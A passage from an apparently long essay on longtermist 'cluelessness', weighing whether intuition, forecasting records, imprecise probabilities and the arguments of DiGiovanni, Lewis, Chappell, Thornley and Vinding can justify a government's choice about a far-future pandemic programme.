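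But his advice is hard for them to follow, because they have already used the manual mode and still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration. By reasoning, Ines can discover that her views are inconsistent or that she has counted the same point twice. She can't work out how much happiness makes up for a year of agony unless she starts with some judgment of that kind. If Greene is right, both advisers should be less confident, but neither has a more reliable faculty to turn to.

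### Numbers too large to imagine

Greene is also one of several philosophers who distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls them "Large Number Sceptics" and tries to answer them with an example. One person suffers two years of excruciating torture, and a great many others each have a sore hangnail for one minute. Pummer asks whether any number of hangnails would be worse than the torture.

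Many people feel sure that no number of minute-long hangnail pains could outweigh torture. Sceptics reply that nobody can imagine the numbers involved. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, and the hangnail pains might have to last billions of years to outweigh the torture. Someone trying to imagine this probably pictures a few hundred years at most, and so underestimates how bad the hangnails would be. The philosopher John Broome says of populations in the tens of billions that "these numbers are beyond intuition".

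Pummer accepts that we can't imagine enormous numbers, and asks what we would think if we could. He starts with quantities that people can grasp. Two years of torture seems worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of hangnail pain. If some enormous number of hangnails would strike us as worse than the torture, we should become at least slightly less confident that the torture is worse as the numbers rise. Many people don't, so Pummer concludes that they have a reason to think their verdict would stay the same however high the number went.

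A sceptic can try the same method in the opposite direction. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on. At that rate, about 630 billion hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer answers that many people lose confidence in this series once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable.

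Pummer's method is sensible, but he extrapolates a long way from a short series. An engineer who sees no strain in a bridge with 4, 8 or 128 people on it shouldn't conclude that it would hold a million. Pummer's answer depends on our confidence weakening gradually, not collapsing at some huge number, and nobody can test this. He also assumes that the intuitions are reliable apart from the problem of size, which Buhler and Greene deny about the far future.

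Still, the method gives Ines a way to respond to scope insensitivity. She could imagine a village of a hundred people in which one is miserable and the rest are content, then a town of ten thousand with the same proportion, and see whether her verdict changes. If it doesn't, she has some reason to extend it to a trillion people. Paul could do the same exercise and reach the opposite verdict at every size. Neither of them would learn from it what proportion of people, or of animals, will actually be miserable.

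### Ngo and DiGiovanni on cooperative instincts

People argued directly about step 4 in the comments on *What is integral altruism?*, a post by Euan McLean, who runs a network for people who want to do good on a wider basis than effective altruism's calculations. Ngo liked the project but thought its passage on cluelessness conceded too much. To Ngo, the passage seemed to imply that people need a model of the entire future before they can decide, when it can be perfectly rational to rely on heuristics and intuitions.

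The commenter who challenged him appears to be DiGiovanni, since the comments present the arguments in DiGiovanni's posts about unawareness as the commenter's own. The commenter replied that anyone who wants to do what is impartially best has a problem with cluelessness, whether or not they calculate. If they rely on a heuristic, he said, they need to explain why it tends to pick out what is impartially best. They could instead give up impartiality, but then they should admit it.

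Ngo answered by comparing the instincts that help one person's life go well with the cooperative instincts that help humanity. He added that someone in a larger group can reasonably believe that playing their part is good, even when the group is too complex for them to understand, and that taking promising steps often works, even for people who can't see in advance where the steps will lead. He said he didn't feel clueless about his own life or about what would make the long-term future better, and he thought avoiding pointless conflict was good in both cases.

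DiGiovanni thought the comparison failed because experience supports people's instincts about their own lives but not about humanity's future. If a good life means, roughly, staying alive in a not too extreme environment, then experience has plausibly honed a person's instincts for that goal. Even someone who has never heard of evolution can see how other people fare when they follow their instincts. A complete hermit without this evidence would have no reason to trust instinct, and would only be lucky if it worked. Choices about humanity's future get no such feedback, the circumstances are radically unfamiliar, and people have repeatedly discovered that what looked helpful was harmful. He made the same objection to Ngo's other two suggestions. Playing one's part makes sense when the larger group gives some feedback, and taking promising steps makes sense when similar steps have worked before.

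His example of a harmful surprise was the AI safety movement. Its founders presumably thought that warning people about a danger would help avert it, but Ngo himself had written that the movement arguably backfired badly.

Ngo thought DiGiovanni was exaggerating the difference. He said we have strong reasons to believe that some process designed our cooperative instincts to let groups cooperate effectively. Individuals also face unprecedented situations in which they get only one attempt, such as emigrating to America in the eighteenth century, living under the threat of nuclear war or choosing whether to alter a child's genes. He compared the AI safety movement to an adolescent organism, learning both from actions that had backfired and from those that had succeeded. He thought the lessons might matter more than the damage, and that one of them was that better use of intuition would have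 prevented many of the mistakes.

To locate their disagreement, Ngo asked whether people would still be clueless about founding such movements if they had a theory of politics and society as good as twentieth-century economics. DiGiovanni said they would, because founding a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike anything such a theory would cover. He added that helping small groups cooperate is very different from making the far future better for everyone. He thought the emigrants may have been clueless too, depending on how far ahead they were looking, and if their choices were justified, he didn't see why instinct would have justified them. He also asked why the lessons were more likely to dominate than the damage already done or future mistakes by people who still knew too little. A third commenter recommended two readings, one of them by Ngo, but DiGiovanni had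 already read both and thought neither answered his objection.

Ngo's emigrant is a good example, but it supports him less than he suggests. A farmer who sailed to Pennsylvania in 1750 was going somewhere new, but he still wanted food, land and safety for his children, and his instincts about whom to trust and when to store grain had served those aims before. If he had chosen badly, he would often have found out within a few years, and his letters home could have warned his neighbours. For a person who wants the year 5000 to go well, the aim is new as well as the circumstances, and no instinct has served it before.

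Honesty also doesn't settle whether the government should spend the money on air filters or hospitals. It is a good reason for Ines not to exaggerate the risk of a pandemic to the minister, whatever happens in the year 5000. Cooperation can even make things worse if people cooperate on something bad. For example, a world without internal conflict could farm miserable animals more efficiently than a quarrelsome one.

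### Understanding and a record of success

DiGiovanni thinks intuition can be trusted on two grounds, an understanding of how an action produces its results and a record of success in similar cases. Both are common in daily life. When you bite into a sandwich, you know enough about food and bodies to be confident that it won't kill you. You can't list every way it might, but it would be arbitrary to invent a hidden mechanism when nothing suggests one. People have also solved many everyday problems without fully understanding them, and the surprises have mostly been small.

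A good track record can make up for some lack of understanding, and vice versa. The cassava cooks had a record but didn't understand why their method worked. The engineers who first landed people on the moon had no record of moon landings, but they understood gravity and rockets and had tested the parts. A theory of society as reliable as the physics of orbits could likewise justify an unprecedented action, which seems a better answer to Ngo's question than DiGiovanni's flat no. But twentieth-century economics wasn't nearly that reliable, so DiGiovanni is probably still right about the case Ngo chose.

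Ines has little of either. She understands how clean air slows an infection, but not what determines whether a civilisation on several planets treats its weakest members well. Much would depend on how later people reflect on their values, how hard they compete with one another, and which arrangements become permanent. Paul can't predict these any better than she can. DiGiovanni thinks people have overlooked many plausible good effects and many plausible bad ones, and that nobody's intuition is precise enough to tell whether the good outweighs the bad. A further dispute is whether an intuition only slightly better than chance would be enough.

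### The argument from past reversals

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate a worry about longtermism by imagining a longtermist in the Middle Ages. That person probably wouldn't have thought of what now looks most important, such as the benefits of science and of bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be in the same position, unaware of the most important considerations.

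DiGiovanni makes this argument from experience. People who try to do good on a large scale have often found a consideration that reversed their earlier verdict. For example, telling the public that farm animals are intelligent is meant to help them, but more animals may suffer if people respond by replacing pigs with a larger number of chickens. Donors who begin with human poverty may notice that farmed animals outnumber people, then that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and then that future beings could outnumber them all. Each time, what seemed to be the main effect of their work becomes a side effect.

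A discovery can also reverse a verdict just by showing that a benefit is smaller than expected. Suppose a programme costs 300 billion dollars and seems to do slightly more good than the hospitals that would otherwise get the money. If its benefits turn out to be a tenth smaller than people thought, the programme is a mistake, even though its direct effects are still good.

A simple model shows how much damage such discoveries could do to Ines's confidence. Suppose that *n* important considerations are still unknown, and that each has an independent chance *q* of reversing the verdict. Today's verdict survives if the number of reversals is even, which has the probability:

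**½ × (1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ)**

If *q* is 10 per cent, a verdict has a 90 per cent chance of still holding after one more discovery, about 66 per cent after five, 55 per cent after ten and 51 per cent after twenty, which is close to a coin toss.

The model's weak point is that *q* might not stay the same. People may find the most important considerations first, so that later ones seldom change the verdict. If *q* starts at 10 per cent and halves with each new consideration, the chance that today's verdict is right never falls below 82 per cent. So a defender of Ines needs evidence that reversals are becoming rarer. Nothing in the history of the subject suggests this yet, but that history is short, and most of the arguments on Buhler's list are only decades old.

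A better objection is that we can call the medieval longtermist mistaken only if we trust our own judgment that science was worth more than forced conversion. If past reversals discredit all large-scale judgments, they discredit that one too, and we can no longer say that the medieval longtermist was wrong. Ngo's reply about learning also applies here. The reversals may reflect people getting better at seeing what matters, just as changes in medicine reflect doctors getting better at treating illness. A patient who knows that doctors used to bleed people can still have good reason to trust a doctor now.

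But medicine improved because doctors could see who recovered. Arguments about the far future have replaced one another without anyone seeing the results. The medieval example also shows, more narrowly, that intelligent people who cared about the long term could have missed the considerations we now think mattered most, without noticing that anything was missing.

### What forecasters have achieved

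Some people are measurably good at predicting events too complicated for anyone to model. This is the best evidence that human judgment can cope with new situations, but it covers only short periods.

Between the 1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. Kahneman and Klein report that, on long-range political questions, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is "simply impossible", which goes further than the evidence, since both groups could have had modest skill. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons,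 but not at predicting which borders would move.

In later tournaments, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people who kept outperforming others on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Their success shows that careful intuition can take account of more than a person can put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this, but denies that we can infer much from it about the far future. The length of a war depends on social forces that forecasters have seen before, whereas the value of the next five thousand years may depend on forces that nobody has thought of. He also notes that superforecasters' probabilities for some of the largest risks differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

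The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 6 per cent. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed.

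In 2025 the institute checked the short-term questions that had resolved by then. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had badly underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. Superforecasters had given about a 2 per cent chance, and specialists about 9 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give either higher or lower estimates of extinction, so three years of results couldn't show whose figure for 2100 to believe. The year 2100 is also only a fortieth of the way to the year 5000. Even a perfect forecast of extinction would leave open whether survival would be good, which is what Ines and Paul disagree about.

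Suppose a forecaster beats chance by 20 percentage points on questions about next year, and this advantage halves every ten years. After a century it is about 0.02 of a point. The real rate of decline is unknown and must vary by subject, as Tetlock's 25-year forecasts suggest. Ines can perhaps be fairly sure that any people alive in the year 5000 will love their children. Whether they will keep animals in misery depends on tastes, laws and technology, and a forecaster in 1700 would have had little chance of predicting factory farms.

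## Can a weak intuition settle a choice that evidence leaves open?

Suppose a little skill does survive over thousands of years, and Ines's intuition about the far future is right 55 per cent of the time. Step 5 of the argument for trusting her is that when forecasts fail, a disposition with a record of success is a better guide than none. Someone who defends step 5 seems to need to show only that her intuition is slightly better than a coin toss, since Ines has nothing else to go on.

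The defender is right about the arithmetic. In 200 decisions like the one about the pandemic programme, with even odds, approval would be the better choice in 100 and the worse choice in the other 100. An intuition that is right 55 per cent of the time would favour approval in 55 of the first hundred and, mistakenly, in 45 of the second. So when Ines feels that the government should approve the programme, the probability that approval is better is 55 per cent.

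A 55 per cent chance that Ines is right is enough to act on if the stakes are equal. Suppose the programme would do 1,000 units of net good if she is right and 1,000 units of net harm if she is wrong. Its expected value is 0.55 × 1,000 − 0.45 × 1,000, or +100, while rejecting it is worth 0. But if a mistake would do more than about 1.22 times as much harm as success would do good, the expected value is negative. Paul, who thinks a cruel future would be much worse than a kind one would be good, could accept the 55 per cent estimate and still vote no.

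### When nobody knows how accurate the intuition is

Nobody can check Ines's accuracy by counting, the way a doctor can find out whether her own hunches are right 55 per cent of the time. If the most anyone can say is that Ines's accuracy is between 40 and 60 per cent, the same calculation puts the probability that the programme is better between 40 and 60 per cent and its expected value between −200 and +200, which leaves the choice as open as it was before.

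An honest intuition can be worse than a coin toss, because intuitions can respond to things other than the truth. A tourist who picks the fullest restaurants will eat well in a town where the locals dine out, but badly in one where the fullest restaurants are next to the coach park. Ines's optimism might respond to which futures are pleasant to imagine, or to which arguments her colleagues find interesting, and nobody knows whether those things make her more or less likely to be right.

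Taking the middle of the range doesn't help the defender, because an intuition that is right 50 per cent of the time is worthless. The defender could better argue that people's intuitions are right more often than not, so Ines's accuracy is more likely to be above 50 per cent than below it. But this argument depends on success on familiar questions carrying over to this one, and there is little support for that in the evidence on how reliable such intuitions are.

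Asking more people doesn't help either. A majority vote of 101 independent advisers would be right about 84 per cent of the time if each had a 55 per cent chance of being right, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each had a 45 per cent chance. If individual accuracy is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, the majority's accuracy could be anywhere from about 2 to about 98 per cent. And if evolution or a shared culture gave the advisers the same leaning, their judgments aren't independent, and a hundred of them may be little more informative than one.

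### Options that cannot be ranked

Philosophers call a range such as 40 to 60 per cent an imprecise probability. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) gives the example of someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is 45 to 65 per cent. Their evidence rules out the numbers outside the range but gives them no good reason to settle on any number inside it. This is different from there being one correct number in the range that they haven't worked out.

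Each probability in the range gives its own expected value, so the expected value is also a range. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) judges long-term strategies by these ranges. He applies the maximality rule to them, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the range.

Suppose the programme's expected value ranges from −40 to +60, depending on which probabilities are used, and rejecting it is worth exactly 0. Approval is better on some of the probabilities and worse on others, so neither option is better overall. Now let Ines's favourable intuition add 5 to the programme's value throughout. The range becomes −35 to +65, which still includes 0, so approval is still not better. If the two options had been equally good, any small improvement to one would have made it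 the better option. They are therefore incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. The intuition would have to add more than 40 to settle the choice.

So Ines's intuition can be a genuine reason without deciding her choice. But options with overlapping ranges can sometimes still be compared. Adding a benefit worth 5 to the programme makes it clearly better, even though the new range of −35 to +65 overlaps almost entirely with the old range of −40 to +60, because the programme is better by 5 at every probability.

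The government still has to do something, and some critics conclude from this that no two options are ever really incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over the other. That seems right, because a minister who has to decide by Friday whether to sign learns nothing from the deadline about the year 5000.

### The unawareness argument

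DiGiovanni extends this reasoning to every choice that people make on impartial grounds, meaning grounds that count everyone's interests equally, wherever and whenever they live. As DiGiovanni summarises it, the argument has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we have to expect, at least roughly, that an idealised version of ourselves who could add up all the possible consequences would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb.
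2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting that idealised self to rank the first action higher, lower or equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
3. **Empirical.** Because of unawareness, if nothing else, our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. This doesn't favour doing nothing, since that is also an action with unknown consequences. People can still act for other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. But the conclusion helps Paul no more than it helps Ines, because hospitals also change who lives and what they do, so their total consequences are just as hard to rank.

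DiGiovanni feels relatively confused about the first premise and about part of the second, the claim that people shouldn't always force themselves to make a best guess. He expects new criticism of those two points to be the most useful.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must have sharp probabilities, meaning single numbers. His best-known example uses two bets on the same claim. In the first, a person loses 10 dollars if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second reverses these outcomes. Anyone who takes both bets gains 5 dollars whether or not the claim is true.

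If someone thinks the claim has a probability of 10 to 80 per cent, the first bet has an expected value between −5 and +12.50 dollars, and the second between −7.50 and +10, so they can't rank either bet against refusing it. The maximality rule, applied to one bet at a time, therefore lets them refuse the first and then the second, even though taking both would guarantee them 5 dollars. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because the first bet is worth taking whenever the probability is below 60 per cent and the second whenever it is above 40.

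In a related argument, a series of trades leaves someone with incomparable options worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must judge each choice without regard to their earlier ones. If they may consider the series as a whole, someone who knows that both bets are coming can see that taking both beats refusing both at every probability, and plan accordingly. This reply is good when people know what is coming, but weaker when they don't. Even if Elga is right, his argument wouldn't help Ines much, because it would require her to have a precise number, and 45 per cent would meet that requirement as well as 55.

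### Lewis on guesses that beat chance

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2023) tries to show that precise probability guesses work in practice. He describes a forecasting question from December 2017 about whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the start of 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. He gave it 10 per cent without looking anything up, and no country scheduled a referendum. Someone with a wide enough range of probabilities couldn't have said that accepting an even-money bet against a referendum was better than refusing it.

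Lewis reports the results of many forecasts, which are stronger evidence than one success. He measures them by the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for "yes" and for "no". A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 on subjects he says he knew very little about, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. He thinks judging an action's long-term effects is a harder task of the same kind, because both involve long chains of uncertain inferences and considerations that the forecaster may have missed.

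DiGiovanni accepts that such records are weak evidence in favour of intuition. But people also have to allow for biases in which possibilities occur to them and for explicit models that give no clear answer, and it isn't clear how to weigh these against the forecasting record. His *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that success at forecasting geopolitics doesn't settle how precise people's probabilities should be in a new domain. This matters because Lewis says the 10 per cent in his own example came mostly from how rarely such things happen, and nobody knows how often civilisations turn out well.

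Lewis also objects that the maximality rule gives a veto to a single dissenting probability, even one we find much less plausible than the rest. He also worries that imprecise beliefs may never respond to evidence. Suppose someone's range of probabilities for a coin landing heads is everything between 0 and 100 per cent. However often they toss it, the original set will include some view on which the results were a fluke, so the range never narrows.

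This happens only if the original set includes views that evidence hardly changes. Suppose instead that the views range from that of someone who has seen one head and nine tails to that of someone who has seen nine heads and one tail. The probability of heads then starts between 10 and 90 per cent. After 100 more tosses with 60 heads, the lowest estimate is 61/110, or 55 per cent, and the highest is 69/110, or 63 per cent, so the whole range is above one half. Imprecise beliefs can therefore improve quickly, but only with observations, and we can't observe the next five thousand years before we have to decide.

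Lewis proposes asking how fragile a probability is, meaning how much it would probably change with more thought. An even chance for a fair coin isn't fragile, but Ines's 55 per cent might be 40 or 70 after a year of research. Lewis thinks people should act on their best guess when they can't improve it. When they can, he considers it a mistake to spend a few minutes on the effects that matter most and years on the ones that are easier to measure. A government that took his advice might therefore pay for some research before it paid for air filters.

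### Chappell on the cost of withholding judgment

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, thinks that people who suspend judgment give up their best chance of being right. He distinguishes difficult questions from those on which nobody could realistically reach a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. He admits that questions about the far future are extremely difficult, but he thinks it is too early to make the much stronger claim that they are hopeless. There might also be a most reasonable probability even if nobody can describe a method for finding it.

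Chappell's main reply is that we should be more confident that DiGiovanni's conclusion is false than that all three premises are true. If impartial grounds never justify preferring one action to another, they don't justify thinking that starting a nuclear war would be worse than not starting one. Chappell thinks anyone who accepts this has gone badly wrong.

DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see that one action has better total consequences than another. People reach that verdict by weighing the consequences, so they can't be more confident in it than in the weighing. Buhler challenged Chappell in the comments with an imaginary "Anti-Richard", who thinks a nuclear war would be good on balance because the survivors might be more peaceful, or because wiser aliens might replace us if nobody survived. Buhler asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell over Anti-Richard. Chappell replied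 that a sceptic can ask the same about any philosophical question, and that people ultimately have to judge which of the competing claims is more credible. Buhler answered that if the two Richards disagreed about whether jumping off a cliff is fatal, the bodies at the bottom would be evidence that settled the question, but no comparable evidence settles their disagreement about nuclear war.

Chappell is persuasive about nuclear war, and I doubt many people could agree with Anti-Richard. Chappell's reply is less helpful for the pandemic programme, because Paul's view isn't absurd.

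Chappell also proposes as a general principle that actions which look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. This is plausible as a default, but it doesn't favour Ines. She and Paul agree that ordinary health spending would save more people for the money, so the principle suggests funding hospitals.

Chappell also uses an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare against the first premise. Suppose you can't rank an Alpine holiday against one at the beach, and adding 20 dollars to either wouldn't change that. Someone randomly puts one ticket in each of two bags and adds 20 dollars to the bag on the right. You know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference between the bags. Yet it seems obvious that you should take the one on the right. If so, people can be justified in preferring an option even though they don't expect a better-informed version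 of themselves to agree.

Buhler objects that an idealised self is better at reasoning but doesn't necessarily have more information. There is also a simpler reason why Hare's bags don't help Ines. Each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag, so everything cancels out except the 20 dollars, as it did when Greaves helped the old lady across the road. The reasons for and against the programme don't cancel out like this.

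### Thorstad and Mogensen on heuristics

In a 2020 paper, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggested that people who can't work out the long-term effects of their choices can still decide rationally by using heuristics, some of which ignore those effects. For example, a donor might pick the charity with the best record of saving lives. Simple rules like this take little effort to follow, and they predict some things more accurately than complicated models, which tend to fit noise in the data.

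DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic justifies an impartial preference only if there is reason to think it favours actions with better total consequences. The donor's rule has a record of finding charities that save lives, but not of finding ones that improve the next five thousand years. The first four steps of the argument for trusting Ines were supposed to provide such a reason for evolved intuitions. Since those steps are weak, she can't defend her intuition by calling it a heuristic. The donor may still have good reasons to save lives that don't depend on total consequences. Whether people may set aside effects they can't assess is a separate question.

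### A competition for critics

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited people to find the flaw in DiGiovanni's argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered ordinary prizes of up to $2,500, and up to $50,000 for an essay good enough to change the debate. Entrants could attack a premise or the inference to the conclusion, or accept the conclusion and explain what an impartial person should do anyway. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the prizes.

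Aldred and Tremlett report that Elliott Thornley won first prize among the 76 entries. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, shared second place with an anonymous author who defended one way of setting aside effects that people can't assess. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but said their views hadn't changed much. They didn't award the large prize, which is still open.

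### Thornley's coin toss

Thornley's cleverest argument grants all three premises and denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so that your probability for it ranges from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. You can choose one of three actions:

- save 100 lives if the claim is true;
- save 100 lives if it is false;
- save one life for certain.

Neither gamble beats the certain rescue at every probability the claim might have. The first gamble saves only half a life on average if that probability is 0.5 per cent, and the second saves only half a life on average if it is 99.5 per cent. So the maximality rule seems to allow you to save one person and ignore both gambles.

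Now toss a fair coin, and take the first gamble on heads and the second on tails. If the claim's probability is *p*, the expected number of lives saved is:

**½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50**

The answer is 50 whatever the value of *p*, so the coin toss beats the certain rescue in every case. By DiGiovanni's own standard, you are therefore justified in preferring it. So some actions are better than others even for someone who is deeply clueless.

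Thornley then generalises the argument to show that, under some standard mathematical assumptions, if an action isn't best on any probability in your range, some random mixture of the other actions beats it on all of them. He concludes that it is wrong to choose such an action, and permissible to choose one that is the single best option on at least one probability. To find one, you can take the probability you would give if forced to name one, and choose whatever is best on that. Clueless people would then choose almost as if they were maximising ordinary expected value.

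He also suggested a test for actions to avoid. Under this test, giving exactly 5 dollars to a charity would be a bad choice if no amount of reflection could show that it was better than both giving 4.99 dollars and giving 5.01 dollars. A commenter pointed out that an action that isn't better than similar alternatives isn't necessarily worse than them, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work.

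Clifton found the argument "really neat", but thought that being best on one probability is very weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. He also dislikes the preference for randomising. Before the coin toss, you prefer tossing to the certain rescue, but once the coin has landed, you have one of the gambles, which you don't prefer to the certain rescue.

Thornley's rule permits either approving or rejecting the pandemic programme, since approval is best on some probabilities and rejection on others. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If the programme is worth between −40 and +60, an even chance of it is worth between −20 and +30, a range that still includes 0. A coin toss helps only when two gambles make up for each other's failures, and there is no other gamble here to make up for the programme's.

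### Vinding's degrees

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues against the maximality rule. In one example, a group of people will be tortured for life unless you act. Your action might prevent all of the torture, but at the worst end of your range of estimates it would add a nanosecond. The rule therefore permits both acting and doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then rules out the added nanosecond, the rule requires you to act. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence should settle the choice when the much stronger evidence before it did not. The problem is worse if the ends of the range are vague, because then nobody can say exactly when the rule starts to require action.

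He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. For a range that includes 0, a simple measure of how much better an action is than doing nothing is:

**degree = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)**

The result lies between −1 and +1. With a range of −40 to +60, the programme scores 20/100, or 0.2. When Ines's intuition shifts the range to −35 to +65, the score rises to 0.3. A weak intuition can therefore make a difference, and Vinding thinks people should back an option more strongly the higher its degree.

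This is the most attractive way to rescue step 5, but the result depends on where the range ends. If Ines's accuracy is anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, the programme's value ranges from −200 to +200, and the degree is 0. If the lower limit were 42 per cent, the degree would be about +0.11, and if it were 38 per cent, about −0.09. Nobody could justify choosing one of these limits over the others. Clifton makes the same objection in general terms, calling the boundaries "hopelessly fuzzy". Vinding replies that fuzzy limits give fuzzy degrees, but that far fewer choices would still be undecidable than under the maximality rule. Mogensen is unsure how to understand degrees here, since whether to prefer one option to another looks like a yes-or-no question.

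To compare two uncertain actions, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one range from the midpoint of the other and divides by the sum of half their widths. Clifton noticed that adding the same background events to both actions can reverse the result. Vinding himself supplied an example, with expected values on four different views of the evidence:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Midpoint of range |
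|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The background changes both actions by −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the difference between them stays the same on every view. Yet including it switches the higher-ranked action from A to B. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because people should care about total outcomes. It looks like a serious fault to me, because whether the government should buy air filters shouldn't depend on events in another galaxy that will happen either way.

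One judge was assessing attacks on his own argument, so the panel's verdict shouldn't count for much by itself. But neither Thornley's essay nor Vinding's is enough to support Ines's choice over Paul's. Thornley's rule permits both choices, and Vinding's measure favours hers only if she can defend the limits of her range.

### Simulated agents

Another entry, *The Learning Trap* (2026), tested clueless decision-makers in computer simulations. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the code and the essay. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, chose the line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and submitted the essay.

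In the first simulation, agents could choose one of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth 0. An agent that chose a project got a noisy reading of that project's value. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Used single probabilities and updated them | about 661 |
| Free-picking | Used ranges and picked at random among the options not yet ruled out | about 670 |
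| Cautious | Used the same ranges but acted only if a project's worst-case value was above 0 | 0 |
| Random | Picked any project | near 0 |

The cautious agent never acted, so it learned nothing and its ranges never narrowed. The free-picking agent started out knowing just as little, but it learned from its random choices. It had eleven options open at the start, fewer than two on average by step 100, and one at the end. The difference between the precise and free-picking agents was within the noise. So in a setting with feedback, treating the safe option as the default did severe harm, while imprecise probabilities did hardly any.

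DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He thinks people with no impartial reason to prefer either option can choose on other grounds, such as compassion. His correction is fair, but the simulation is still a useful warning against concluding that we shouldn't try because we can't tell.

Another model in the essay compares staying in a familiar area, which earns 1 unit per step, with exploring an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar area turns out well, it earns 2 units per step. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 units, earns nothing for that step and goes home. Compared with staying, exploring over *T* steps therefore gains *T* units if it goes well and loses 51 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 51/(*T* + 51). That threshold is 84 per cent for 10 steps, 34 per cent for 100 and 9 per cent for 500. An agent who can say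 only that the chance lies between 15 and 90 per cent should explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better at every probability in that range.

DiGiovanni objected that we could discover some new considerations without discovering all those that could reverse the verdict, and that nobody knows *T*. If *T* might be as low as 100, a 15 per cent chance of success is no longer enough, and the two policies are incomparable again. The model also assumes that an explorer who finds trouble can go home at a fixed loss, but settlers who spread suffering to other planets might not be able to undo it.

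Ines's choice is closer to the essay's remaining model, in which an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, agents that acted on a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. But the code generated each guess independently of the truth, so the agents could only have done better by luck. If the guesses had been right 55 per cent of the time, the agents would have beaten the coin. Ines can't tell whether her intuition is slightly accurate or unrelated to the truth, because she will never learn the result either.

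## What follows for efforts to reduce future risks?

Even if Ines learned that humanity's long future would be good, the government still wouldn't know whether to buy the air filters. A goal has outcome robustness if reaching it would be good once we count all the consequences. An action has implementation robustness if it makes its intended goal more likely. Ines's sense that humanity ought to go on is about the goal, so at most it supports outcome robustness. It doesn't help the government choose an action, just as wanting a patient to live doesn't help a doctor choose a drug.

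Doubts about the value of survival and about the programme's effect on it also compound. Suppose Ines is 57 per cent confident that survival would be good and 60 per cent confident that the programme makes survival more likely rather than less. If the two questions are independent and the stakes are equal, the programme does good when she is right about both (0.57 × 0.60) or wrong about both (0.43 × 0.40). The chance that it does good is therefore about 51 per cent, which is only about 1 point above even odds, compared with 7 points for her intuition alone.

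### Why attempts to help can backfire

To change the distant future on purpose, people need a chain of causes they can rely on. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, compares two kinds of causal link. A light switch works whatever the weather or people's mood. Greaves's helper, who changed which child was born by stopping for an old lady, did so only because countless other things also happened as they did. Friederich thinks we can ignore links like the helper's, since nobody can predict or control them. But an action with one dependable effect on the future usually has several, and these can work against each other.

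His main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The research would show whether the method is feasible, politicians would learn that it is an option, and a government might eventually use it. But politicians who think they have a remedy may also do less to cut emissions, and the planet could end up warmer than if nobody had done the research. The particles would also change rainfall. Even a small trial could weaken the will to cut emissions, so it is hard to test the method without running part of the risk.

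Friederich gives several other examples:

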